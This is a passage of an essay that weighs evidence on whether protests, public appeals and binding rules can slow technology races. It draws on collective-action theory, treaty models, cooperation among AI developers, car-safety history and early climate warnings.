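*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), by Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, uses something close to the unselected list of campaigns that Harrison's study lacks. Gethin and Pons started from nearly every protest in the United States between 2017 and 2022 and identified 14 waves, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the climate. They compared national opinion before and after each wave began, then compared counties that had many protests with counties that had few. In the national comparison, the effect of the event that provoked a protest can look like an effect of the protest itself. The county comparison misses influence that spreads through national news. Because the two comparisons have different weaknesses, they are more convincing together than either is alone.

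In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons found that protests set off a burst of tweets and internet searches, but online interest returned to normal within two weeks. The protests had minimal effects on opinion, votes and legislation. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after George Floyd's death in 2020, which increased support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. Size alone can't explain this, because the 2017 Women's March drew more people.

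Other researchers have found larger effects by using rain as a natural experiment. Rain keeps people away from protests more or less at random, so a difference in later votes between places with unexpected rain and places without it may be due to the protest. Michael Dickens reviews five such studies in *Do protests work?*. In one, rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009 reduced the Republicans' later vote share by about 1.6 percentage points. In another, places where it rained on the first Earth Day, in 1970, had more birth defects a decade later, presumably because weaker support for environmental protection led to more pollution.

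Dickens, who has donated to the protest group PauseAI US, pooled the results for three peaceful movements and found an average gain of about 1.6 points in vote share or a similar measure of support. To allow for unpublished studies that found no effect, he added an equal number of imaginary ones, and the gain fell to 0.8 points. All three were large, nationwide American movements.

The method is disputed. It works only if rain affects the outcome solely through the protest. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, identifies 194 possible violations of that condition across studies that use weather this way, and calculates that plausible side effects of weather are often large enough to overturn published results. One check is whether rain on other days also predicts the outcome, which it should not. The Earth Day study passes this test. Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*,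 credit the Black Lives Matter protests with a Democratic gain in 2020, but Dickens notes that rain a month before those protests began predicted nearly as large a gain, and he left the study out of his average.

Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage, moderate evidence that it affects votes, and only suggestive evidence that it changes environmental policy or emissions. The effects also depend on tactics and context. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, found that road blockades and similar protests by the German group Last Generation had no direct effect on environmental attitudes or support for the Green Party. Sato and Haselswerdt (2022) found that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida,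 American states with more marches for gun control were more likely to advance gun-control bills, but the marches did not seem to discourage bills that loosened gun laws.

A shift of one or two points can decide a close election, but a technology race may outlast several elections, and protest rarely lasts that long. *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024) examined 1.2 million protest events worldwide and found that even movements with more than ten consecutive days of protest lasted 16 days on average. *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (Brookings, 2026) argues that protest reliably changes policy only when lasting organisations sustain it and keep pressing legislators afterwards.

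## The view that only rules binding every competitor work

Some people think public pressure can change a technology race only by producing a rule that binds every competitor. On this view, public concern matters because it can influence legislators, but appeals to the competitors' consciences are wasted. The argument comes mainly from three writers who wrote about pressure groups, overpopulation and environmental treaties.

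### Olson and Hardin on appeals to conscience

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act to further their shared interest unless somebody coerces them or rewards them separately for contributing. He thought this was true "even when there is unanimous agreement" about the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists had previously assumed that people who share an interest will act together to further it.

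Olson made an exception for small groups, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit it creates. In the ten-firm race described earlier, a racer does total damage of 10 and bears a tenth of it. If the same damage fell on only two firms, a racer would bear 5, which would cancel its gain from racing. But Olson expected even small groups to usually do less than was best for them.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) applied similar reasoning to a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin pointed out that nobody tries to stop a bank robber solely by "a verbal appeal to his sense of responsibility". His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority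 of the people affected". Such coercion can stop short of a ban. Parking meters and fines, for example, let people park for as long as they like but make longer stays increasingly expensive.

Hardin also thought that relying on conscience could make things worse. He wrote that voluntary taxes "would favor the conscienceless". In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he described how restraint collapses when one selfish person gains an advantage over those who hold back, and some of them then stop holding back because they are losing out.

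Hardin's critics objected that governments and private owners are not the only sources of rules. *Tragedy Revisited* (2018), a retrospective in the journal Science, credits the Nobel laureate Elinor Ostrom with notable work challenging his emphasis on those sources. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Hardin conceded that he should have called the commons "unmanaged", since a managed one may work or fail.

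The experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure*, in which groups managed a shared pool of resources, suggests that rules people make for themselves also work better with penalties. Almost all the groups (96%) agreed on a conservation plan, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking it. The median score was about 398 tokens for groups with penalties and 358 for those without. The groups chose whether to have penalties, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

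### Barrett on treaties

A national law can bind every firm in one country. If the competitors are in several countries, their governments have to agree, and nobody can force a government to join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asks which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and the members would want to carry out any punishment they threaten.

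*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) includes an example with five identical countries. A country that holds back gives up 4 units of payoff, but every country, including itself, gains 3.

| Countries holding back | Each of them ends at | Each other country ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

Suppose all five countries sign a treaty to hold back. If one leaves, its payoff rises from 11 to 12. The other four could threaten to abandon the treaty in response, but nobody would believe them, because they get 8 each by continuing and nothing by giving up. A country also gains by leaving when the treaty has four or three members. With two members, it loses by leaving, because the remaining member would give up as well, and the payoff of the country that left would fall from 2 to 0. The treaty therefore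 ends up with two members, and the five countries together gain 22 of a possible 55.

In this kind of example, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of holding back divided by the benefit it gives each country. For the ten-firm race, where the cost is 5 and the benefit 1, the number is six, the same as Schelling's *k*. Now suppose the technology is twice as dangerous, so that each racer does damage of 2 to every firm. Universal restraint becomes three times as valuable to each firm, but the number that will hold back falls from six to three. With more at stake, six members would keep holding back even if several of them left, so each can leave without ending the agreement. A warning that persuaded every firm of the greater danger would therefore reduce the number willing to hold back.

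Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would do the most good. In his model, a treaty among 150 countries can hold if each gains almost nothing from it, because a single departure would give the rest reason to stop cooperating. The problem persists when countries deal with each other repeatedly, because those that are supposed to punish a defector may prefer to renegotiate. But two countries can always sustain full cooperation in the model, so a technology that only two countries can build is a much easier case.

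High membership and compliance can therefore make a treaty look more successful than it is. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, observes that countries have an exemplary record of complying with their treaties, but they may be signing only treaties that require little of them. Negotiators may have to choose between requiring much of a few countries and little of many. According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a treaty that cuts emissions substantially has to give countries reasons to make deep commitments, stay in and comply.

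The solution is to make staying out less attractive, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did by restricting trade with non-members. Suppose in the original ten-firm race, members refuse to do business with outsiders, and an outsider loses 1 from each refusal. With six members, an outsider loses 6 by staying out and only 4 by joining, so the other four firms join. With three members, it loses only 3 by staying out, so nobody else joins. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar idea from the economist William Nordhaus, in which countries in a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

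This example leaves out the harm the refusals do to the members. Barrett warns that trade sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. The threat is more credible when members fear that the production they restrict will move to countries outside the treaty.

Barrett also warns against carelessly applying his results to firms. Firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce, so their agreements need not be self-enforcing. But many countries prohibit cartel agreements, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Competitors who agree to slow down together might therefore need permission from the state.

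### Five conditions for cooperation between AI developers

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so Olson's exception for small groups might apply to them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out five conditions that make cooperation between such companies more likely. They define cooperation as each company maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety and related precautions while still competing in other ways. The payoffs in the table are invented for illustration.

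| Condition | What each of two companies believes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The other will probably take care | – |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both take care | 6 |
| Low exposure | Taking care alone costs little | −4 |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone gains little | 8 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both cut corners | 0 |

With these payoffs, trust makes no difference, because even a company that is certain its rival will take care gets 8 by cutting corners and only 6 by taking care. If a law imposes a fine of 3 for cutting corners, a company that does so gets 5 instead of 8 when its rival takes care, and −3 instead of 0 when its rival also cuts corners. A company then does better by taking care if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. With a fine above 4, it does better by taking care whatever it expects its rival to do, while a fine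 of 2 or less is too small for trust to matter.

Between those levels, an appeal could decide the outcome by changing what companies believe about each other. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation may depend on common knowledge that several parties share a concern. A letter signed by people at rival companies could provide some of that knowledge, though signing a letter is much easier than taking care.

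They also ask why drug companies, which gain by reaching the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and market pressure make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They also compare two American schemes in which an industry regulates itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. Two schemes in very different industries are weak evidence, but they fit the view that voluntary cooperation works best when backed by compulsion.

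### Who demands the rules

Appeals usually have to come before rules, because rules depend on public demand. Hardin's own formula requires a majority to agree to the coercion, and people won't accept coercion to avoid a danger they have never heard of.

Olson's theory makes it hard to see where that demand would come from. The public is a very large group, and each person benefits from a safety law whether or not they campaigned for it. In a later encyclopedia article, *collective action*, Olson (2008) points out that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them. Large groups that do organise usually offer members something extra, such as the insurance and referrals that professional associations provide. Olson accepted that altruistic people might act for a group without such rewards, but thought this usually made no practical difference.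 The mass protests of recent years suggest that he underestimated how many people will turn out, although few protest movements last.

Someone who thinks only binding rules work can accept that appeals come before the rules, provided the appeals are aimed at voters and legislators. But appeals to companies can also lead to rules, as the Nestlé boycott seems to have done, so they are not necessarily wasted.

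### Rules written by incumbents

The companies that a rule is meant to restrain may end up writing it. Olson's theory predicts this, because a few large firms can organise far more easily than millions of consumers. Olson quotes Adam Smith's complaint that when the legislature regulates disputes between masters and workmen, "its counsellors are always the Masters".

A company that asks for regulation may still be sincere. Askell and colleagues describe Microsoft's call for rules on facial recognition that would require companies to invest in reducing its risks. A careful company has good reason to want such a rule, but so does a large company that can afford the cost more easily than its smaller rivals. The request alone doesn't show a company's motive.

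Hardin answered complaints about unfairness by saying that an alternative to the commons "need not be perfectly just to be preferable". That is a good defence of an unfair rule that prevents ruin, but some rules favour incumbents without reducing the danger. If an eleventh firm joined the ten-firm race, every firm would end at −6. With a licence that kept it out, the other ten would each end at −5, so they would all support the licence while continuing to race. The better test of a rule is whether it makes racing less profitable for the firms already in the race.

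### Safeguards that began with one party

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) list fifty older mechanisms for checking power or preventing mistakes, and say that almost every one began as a single rule "taken by one party without waiting for the rest". This counts against the view that only rules binding everyone work, because if that were true, safeguards should rarely start with one party acting alone. They conclude that one AI company can start alone by publishing who has the authority to stop its systems, and how long it takes to build and to check each new generation.

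The list does not support the claim about origins. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples "purely illustrative". They chose them to illustrate principles of good governance, ranked them by how familiar they expected each name to be to a general reader, and tagged each one with the question about AI it illustrates, such as who inside an organisation can say no. The tags do not cover who started the mechanism, whether competitors were free to ignore it, or what happened to similar efforts that failed.

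Many of the entries are also poor examples of acting alone. About half cite a statute, treaty or constitution, including the laws behind car recalls, roadworthiness tests and published company accounts. One legislature may have acted before others, but its law bound every company in its jurisdiction. Other entries are not safeguards adopted by a competitor, such as Ulysses tied to the mast, the philosophical principle of falsifiability and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

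Toyota let any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord, without waiting for other carmakers to do the same. But finding faults early can benefit the company that does it, so Toyota's example is weak evidence about safeguards that help rivals. Rosenbacke and three colleagues hope that AI companies will benefit in a similar way, because hospitals and banks will prefer systems whose safety decisions they can defend. They concede that if buyers don't ask for this, the first company to adopt better governance will pay for it and get nothing in return. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

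Their proposal is closer to the view that only binding rules work than the claim about fifty mechanisms suggests. The step they want one company to take alone does not require it to slow down. For costly restraints, such as halting a training run, they propose a contract that takes effect only when a set number of companies have signed, and they expect that binding unwilling companies will require a law. They cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed, long before legislation took over that role. The association began without a law, but it could penalize its members from the start.

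## Whether safety campaigns changed the course of the car

Americans have campaigned against the dangers of cars for more than a century. The number of motor vehicles in the country grew from 8,000 in 1900 to almost 300 million in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Few campaigns asked people to give up cars, so that growth does not mean the campaigns failed. Most wanted cars to go more slowly, to protect people better in a crash, or to stay out of particular places.

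### Speed governors and jaywalkers

In 1910 most Americans thought of a city street as a place for everyone. Children played there, and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. In *Street Rivals*, a history of how that changed, Norton (2007) argues that even many motorists agreed that streets were not for fast driving, and that a driver who went faster than a horse was to blame for any harm. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour.

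According to Norton, well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians, and according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, half of those pedestrians were children under 16. Cities held "safety weeks" with parade floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the streets.

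Police could hardly enforce the low speed limits, so some campaigners proposed governors, devices that would stop a car from going above a set speed. In a 1926 survey, 318 police chiefs wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour.

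That November the city's voters rejected the law by 92,427 to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. The votes in favor were only a third of the number of signatures on the petitions. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large corporations, while supporters had only $1,392.66, all from one manufacturer. But money alone probably doesn't explain a defeat of more than six to one. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed the law.

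One of the opponents' arguments was that the law would build a wall around the city, because no car could enter without a governor, and that business would suffer. This is the problem with unilateral restraint. A national rule that every new car must have a governor would have escaped that objection, though voters might have disliked it just as much. (Opponents also pointed out that a driver could still put the car in neutral and coast downhill at any speed.)

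The petition frightened the carmakers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom", into making their own public appeal to persuade people that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety. Laws restricting pedestrians had mostly failed. Judges struck them down, people ignored painted crosswalks, and in one case women hit policemen with their parasols.

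Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling pedestrians they were jaywalking, and at a New York safety parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. In Los Angeles, a traffic commission whose president was Studebaker's top regional salesman hired a researcher to write a traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it advertised the new rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders, who usually hurried back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. Arrests became common only later. Cities across the country copied the code.

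The industry also influenced the news. A carmakers' association gave newspapers blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and sent back its own statistics on who was at fault. Before the first form came back, one of the association's leaders had announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. In five large newspapers, Norton counted 119 articles using some form of the word "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone.

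A pedestrian gains only a few seconds by crossing in the middle of a block, less than a firm stands to gain in the ten-firm race, so a little embarrassment can be enough to stop the practice. But it is hard to say how much the ridicule achieved, because the number of vehicles nearly tripled between 1920 and 1929, and fast cars gave people good reason to leave the street whether or not anyone laughed at them. Norton acknowledges that drivers could force people off the road by speed alone, and that most pedestrians went on crossing wherever they thought it was safe. The campaign probably influenced the law and whom people blamed for deaths more than it influenced how pedestrians behaved.

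The campaigners of the 1920s left the car's trajectory unchanged. The Cincinnati petition may even have set them back, since it organised their opponents.

### Nader and the 1966 safety act

In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers knowingly sold dangerous designs. General Motors, whose Chevrolet Corvair was the subject of the first chapter, hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate committee. That September the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law. It required the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars, so a manufacturer could add safety equipment without worrying that a rival would undercut it by leaving the equipment out.

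Nader was only one reason for the act. Annual road deaths rose by 40% between 1961 and 1966, which would have put pressure on Congress anyway and helped create an audience for his book. But the scandal over the detectives made the act much harder to oppose, and that scandal probably would not have happened without the book.

The table combines FHWA's figures with the 2025 estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

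| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 85 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2025 | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1966 and 2025 the death rate per mile fell by 80%, but Americans drove 3.6 times as far, so deaths fell by only 28%. At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 people would have died in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the rate fell further, to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the second-lowest half-year rate on record, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

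The rate had been falling long before 1966, so the act can't be credited with the whole improvement. The rate fell by about 3.2% a year from 1923 to 1965 and by about 2.7% a year from 1966 to 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate in 2025 would have been about 0.74, lower than it actually was. The act may still have helped, because early progress may have been easier, and progress had nearly stopped by the 1960s. The rate fell by 9% in the decade before the act and by 41% in the decade after it, although the later decade includes the 1973 oil crisis and the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour that followed. How effective the act looks in this table therefore depends heavily on which years are compared.

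Evidence about particular devices is more useful. Seat belts became compulsory in new American cars in 1968, but for years most people didn't wear them, and states began to require their use only in 1984. 24/7 Wall St. (2022) reports the regulator's estimates that belts saved 195 lives in 1966 and more than 17,000 in 2005. Requiring manufacturers to install belts was therefore not enough, and governments also had to require drivers to wear them.

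### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required equipment, but they assumed that people would drive as they had before. Peltzman theorized that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one, and so take more risks to get somewhere sooner.

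To test this, he estimated how the death rate between 1947 and 1965 varied with factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and used this to predict what the rate would have been after 1965 without regulation. The actual rate was about the same as the prediction. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

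The method assumes that the old relationships continued to hold after 1965. The long-run figures also show that a forecast of the death rate can change greatly depending on the years it starts from. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham re-examined the question with more years of data. They found some evidence that drivers take more risks in safer cars, but found that the added protection greatly outweighed this effect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had adopted seat-belt laws at different times, which gave them a better comparison than a single national series. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others.

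Drivers probably do respond to safety equipment, as Peltzman argued, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit. The act's effect is best labeled *made safer*. The act did not slow the spread of cars. The average licensed driver covered about 9,200 miles in 1966 and about 13,700 in 2024.

Most of the safety equipment protects people inside the car, and the recent record is much worse for people outside it. American pedestrian deaths rose by over 80%, from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, while total road deaths rose by 26%. Pedestrian deaths have fallen somewhat since. Cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025 even as total deaths fell, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026). Americans also bought larger vehicles and started using smartphones, which can explain these trends without Peltzman's theory.

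Most road deaths happen in poorer countries, many of which have weaker vehicle standards. The World Health Organization estimated in its 2023 status report that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, about 5% fewer than in 2010, although the number of vehicles had grown a great deal.

### Protests against urban motorways

In 1956 Congress approved and funded 41,000 miles of interstate motorway, to be finished by 1969. Planners ran many of the routes through the middle of cities and at first met little opposition. Protests, now known as the freeway revolts, spread across the country after residents saw what the early roads did to their neighbourhoods.

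Some of the protests worked. In 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors rejected seven of the city's ten planned freeways, and in 1970 the governor of Massachusetts suspended most freeway construction in and around Boston. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2019) looked for the same effect nationally by comparing built roads with the original plans. It found that construction departed further from the plans as the protests and the policies that followed them grew, especially in central neighbourhoods.

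The residents had good reason to object. *Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways* (Brinkman and Lin, 2024), a later version of the study, found that motorways slowed growth in central neighbourhoods compared with outlying ones. People further out gained more from faster journeys than they lost from living near the road, while people near the centre lost more than they gained. In a model of Chicago, the harm to local quality of life accounts for a third of the motorways' contribution to the central city's decline. Much of that harm comes from the barrier the road creates between two sides of a neighbourhood.

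This pattern of gains and losses also helps explain why the residents could organise, which Olson thought large groups rarely do. A family whose street lies in the path of a motorway has a great deal at stake and can easily find others in the same position. The protesters also faced a single builder, the government. When San Francisco gave up a road, no rival company built it for profit.

The protests stopped some roads and may have moved others to places where people complained less. They did not reduce driving nationally. Americans drove twice as many miles in 1972 as in 1956.

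### The Netherlands after 1971

In 1971 about 3,300 people died on Dutch roads. Streetsblog's *The Origins of Holland's 'Stop Murdering Children' Street Safety Movement* (2013) says that 500 of them were children, while other accounts give between 400 and 450. Vic Langenhoff, a senior writer on the newspaper *De Tijd* whose child was among those killed, wrote a series of articles that began under the headline "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the Child Murder"). He wanted buses to take children to school, but the campaign that adopted the headline as its name in 1972 had broader aims. In an account of itself from about 1992, held by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, the group said that there were too many cars, that they went too fast, and that people should divide street space more fairly. In its early years it mostly used banners and petitions.

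The focus on children was effective, though it did not reflect the statistics. A 1978 SWOV paper remarked that the Netherlands had a "Stop the Child Murder" campaign but no "Stop the Murder of the Elderly", although the facts fully justified one. The paper attributed the difference to the emotional weight of a child's death.

Some results came quickly. A 1972 television documentary showed children in De Pijp, a crowded part of Amsterdam, campaigning for a street without cars, and the city created several play streets that year, according to Streetsblog's *How Children Demanding Play Streets Changed Amsterdam* (2013). The *woonerf*, a residential street where bends, trees and benches force drivers to slow to about walking pace, also spread through Dutch towns. The government gave it legal status in 1976.

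SWOV expected just under 2,000 Dutch road deaths in 1980. There are now around 600 a year, according to *Stop de Kindermoord Protests Led to NL Road Safety* by Dutch Reach, a group that promotes cycling safety. That is not many more than the number of children killed on Dutch roads in 1971. In that year the Netherlands and the United States had almost the same road death rate, at about 25 and 26 per 100,000 people. By 2016 the Dutch rate had fallen to about 3.5 and the American rate to about 12.

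The campaign had powerful help in bringing this about. 99% Invisible's *De Fiets is Niets* describes a study that had already convinced nearly everyone that the country couldn't build all the roads its growing traffic would need. During the oil crisis of late 1973, the government banned private driving on certain Sundays to save fuel. Children cycled on empty motorways, and bicycle shops sold out. In 1974 and 1975 the government also introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers and made seat belts and moped helmets compulsory. All of these measures probably saved lives, but the rules on alcohol, seat belts and helmets have little to do with street design.

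American figures provide a rough check on whether the oil crisis explains the fall in Dutch road deaths. American road deaths fell by 16% in 1974, though people drove only 2.5% less, so a fuel shortage with lower speed limits can save many lives without a campaign for safer streets. But by 1980 American deaths were back above 51,000, just 5% below their 1971 level, while the Dutch total had fallen by about 40%. The oil crisis therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two countries.

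The remaining explanations are the campaign, the new traffic laws and the earlier doubts about road building, and the national totals can't separate their effects. Some Dutch planners were experimenting with slower streets before the campaign began, so the designs did not depend on it. Stop de Kindermoord probably brought forward reforms that had other supporters, and gave priority to residential streets where children played. It does not deserve credit for the whole fall from 3,300 deaths to 600, though some cycling advocates come close to claiming that it does.

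The Dutch did not give up cars. Dutch Reach notes that traffic of all kinds has soared since 1972. The reforms moved traffic off some streets and made the rest safer.

### New York's congestion charge

Since January 5, 2025, most drivers have had to pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. The economist William Vickrey first proposed a charge for Manhattan in the 1950s. Each driver who enters a crowded street slows down all the others but doesn't pay for their lost time, so too many people drive. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) lists the earlier failed attempts. Congress blocked a plan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987, and the state Assembly failed to pass a third in 2008. The state approved the current scheme in 2019 but suspended it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start. It revived the scheme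 that November, with the charge cut from $15 to $9.

The charge has reduced traffic. In its first year, 27 million (11%) fewer vehicles entered the zone, and the charge raised more than $550 million for public transport after costs, according to *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), a press release from the MTA, the transport authority that runs the charge.

Cook and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the charge by comparing Google Maps data for New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities. Speeds in the zone rose by 15% in the first four months, but the gain then fell to 10%, probably because some drivers returned once they noticed that the roads were clearer. Traffic also sped up slightly outside the zone, although opponents had expected the charge to push traffic into other neighbourhoods.

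Researchers disagree about whether congestion pricing made the air cleaner. The MTA quotes a Cornell University study in which fine-particle pollution in the zone fell by 22%. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports a fall of 13% beyond what weather and regional trends would predict. But Cook and colleagues detected no effect, and the city's health commissioner concluded that air quality across New York "was not any different because of congestion pricing" (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*). The larger estimates look too high. Vehicles produce only part of the fine particles in a city's air, so removing 11% of vehicles should normally reduce the total by less than 11%.

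The safety results are also modest. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Congestion Relief Zone Results After Year One Suggest Notable Road Safety Benefits* reports that crashes in the zone fell from 549 a month in the year before the charge to 496 a month in the six months after it began. In a comparison area, crashes fell from 502 to 492 a month, so the charge may have prevented about 40 a month. The effect on crashes that injure or kill people was less clear, possibly because the remaining cars go faster.

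The charge works like the penalty in the ten-firm race. Two studies that Cook and colleagues cite found that public opinion of the charge improved after it began. One of them suggests that people find it hard to predict the effects of such a policy before they experience it. If so, polls taken before a rule takes effect may underestimate the support it could eventually have.

### How far the market made people depend on cars

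Historians disagree about whether the market drove the spread of cars, as the comparison with other technology races assumes. Norton describes one group who think Americans simply preferred driving and rebuilt their cities to suit cars. Others argue that planners and motoring interests rebuilt the cities first, which left people little choice but to drive. Norton adds that before anyone could build a city for cars, people had to accept that streets were for driving.

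The early figures support the first group. Between 1920 and 1930, the number of vehicles nearly tripled and the miles driven more than quadrupled, while the total length of public roads grew by only 5%. Governments paved and improved many existing roads, but Americans were clearly buying cars in huge numbers long before the interstates. A large majority of Cincinnati's voters also chose to protect fast cars.

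Governments did much more from the 1950s onwards. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of the interstates. Zoning laws separated homes from shops and workplaces, which put many daily errands beyond walking distance. Most cities also required developers to provide parking with every new building. The economist Donald Shoup argued in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005) that these requirements hide the cost of parking in the price of everything else, so people who don't drive help pay for drivers' parking.

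Consumers and competing manufacturers were enough to spread the car, but dependence on it owes much more to public decisions. A government can reverse its own decisions without the agreement of competing carmakers. The lock-in that worried Collingridge makes this harder than it sounds, because people who have bought homes they can reach only by car will vote to keep driving cheap.

### The car and the three views

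The history of the car offers no evidence that appeals can stop a profitable technology. No campaign lastingly reduced how many cars Americans bought or how far they drove. The proposal to build a speed limit into the engine, the most direct attack on what made cars valuable, lost by more than six to one. But this history is a weak test, because hardly anyone tried to stop the car. It is better evidence of how much people can change a technology's effects as it spreads. Americans are now more than three times as likely as the Dutch to die on the road, though both countries adopted the car.

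The freeway revolts are the strongest example of public pressure stopping something. They halted projects with large budgets and powerful supporters. But no competing companies were involved, so the revolts are poor evidence that protest could stop a company from selling a profitable product.

The 1966 act, seat-belt laws and the congestion charge fit the view that only binding rules work, because each applied to everyone at once. Two of them also followed appeals of some kind, a best-selling book before the 1966 act and several decades of argument by economists before the congestion charge. But the view goes too far if it means that nothing improves until every competitor is bound. A Dutch town that slowed its traffic didn't need other towns to do the same, because its own residents got most of the benefit.

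## Whether climate warnings reduced fossil-fuel use

Fossil fuels are a stronger test of public appeals than cars, because scientists, campaigners and eventually most governments have asked people to burn less of them. Burning coal, oil or gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the whole planet for centuries. Whoever burns the fuel gets all the energy but bears only a tiny part of the damage.

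### Sixty years of warnings

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's scientific advisers warned that CO2 from fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. They suggested studying ways to cool the planet artificially, but did not propose burning less fuel. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the CO2 in the air would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the warming trend was not natural variation. Four years later governments signed the United Nations climate convention, which aims to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but sets no binding limits on emissions.

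The table lists these and later events alongside emissions figures from the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), converted from carbon to CO2.

| Year | Warning or agreement | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes) | Tonnes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| 1988 | Hansen's testimony | 21.9 | 4.3 |
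| 1990 | First report of the UN's climate panel | 22.7 | 4.3 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 22.5 | 4.1 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 | 4.1 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35.4 | 4.7 |
| 2018 | Greta Thunberg's first school strike | 36.7 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | – | 38.6 | 4.7 |

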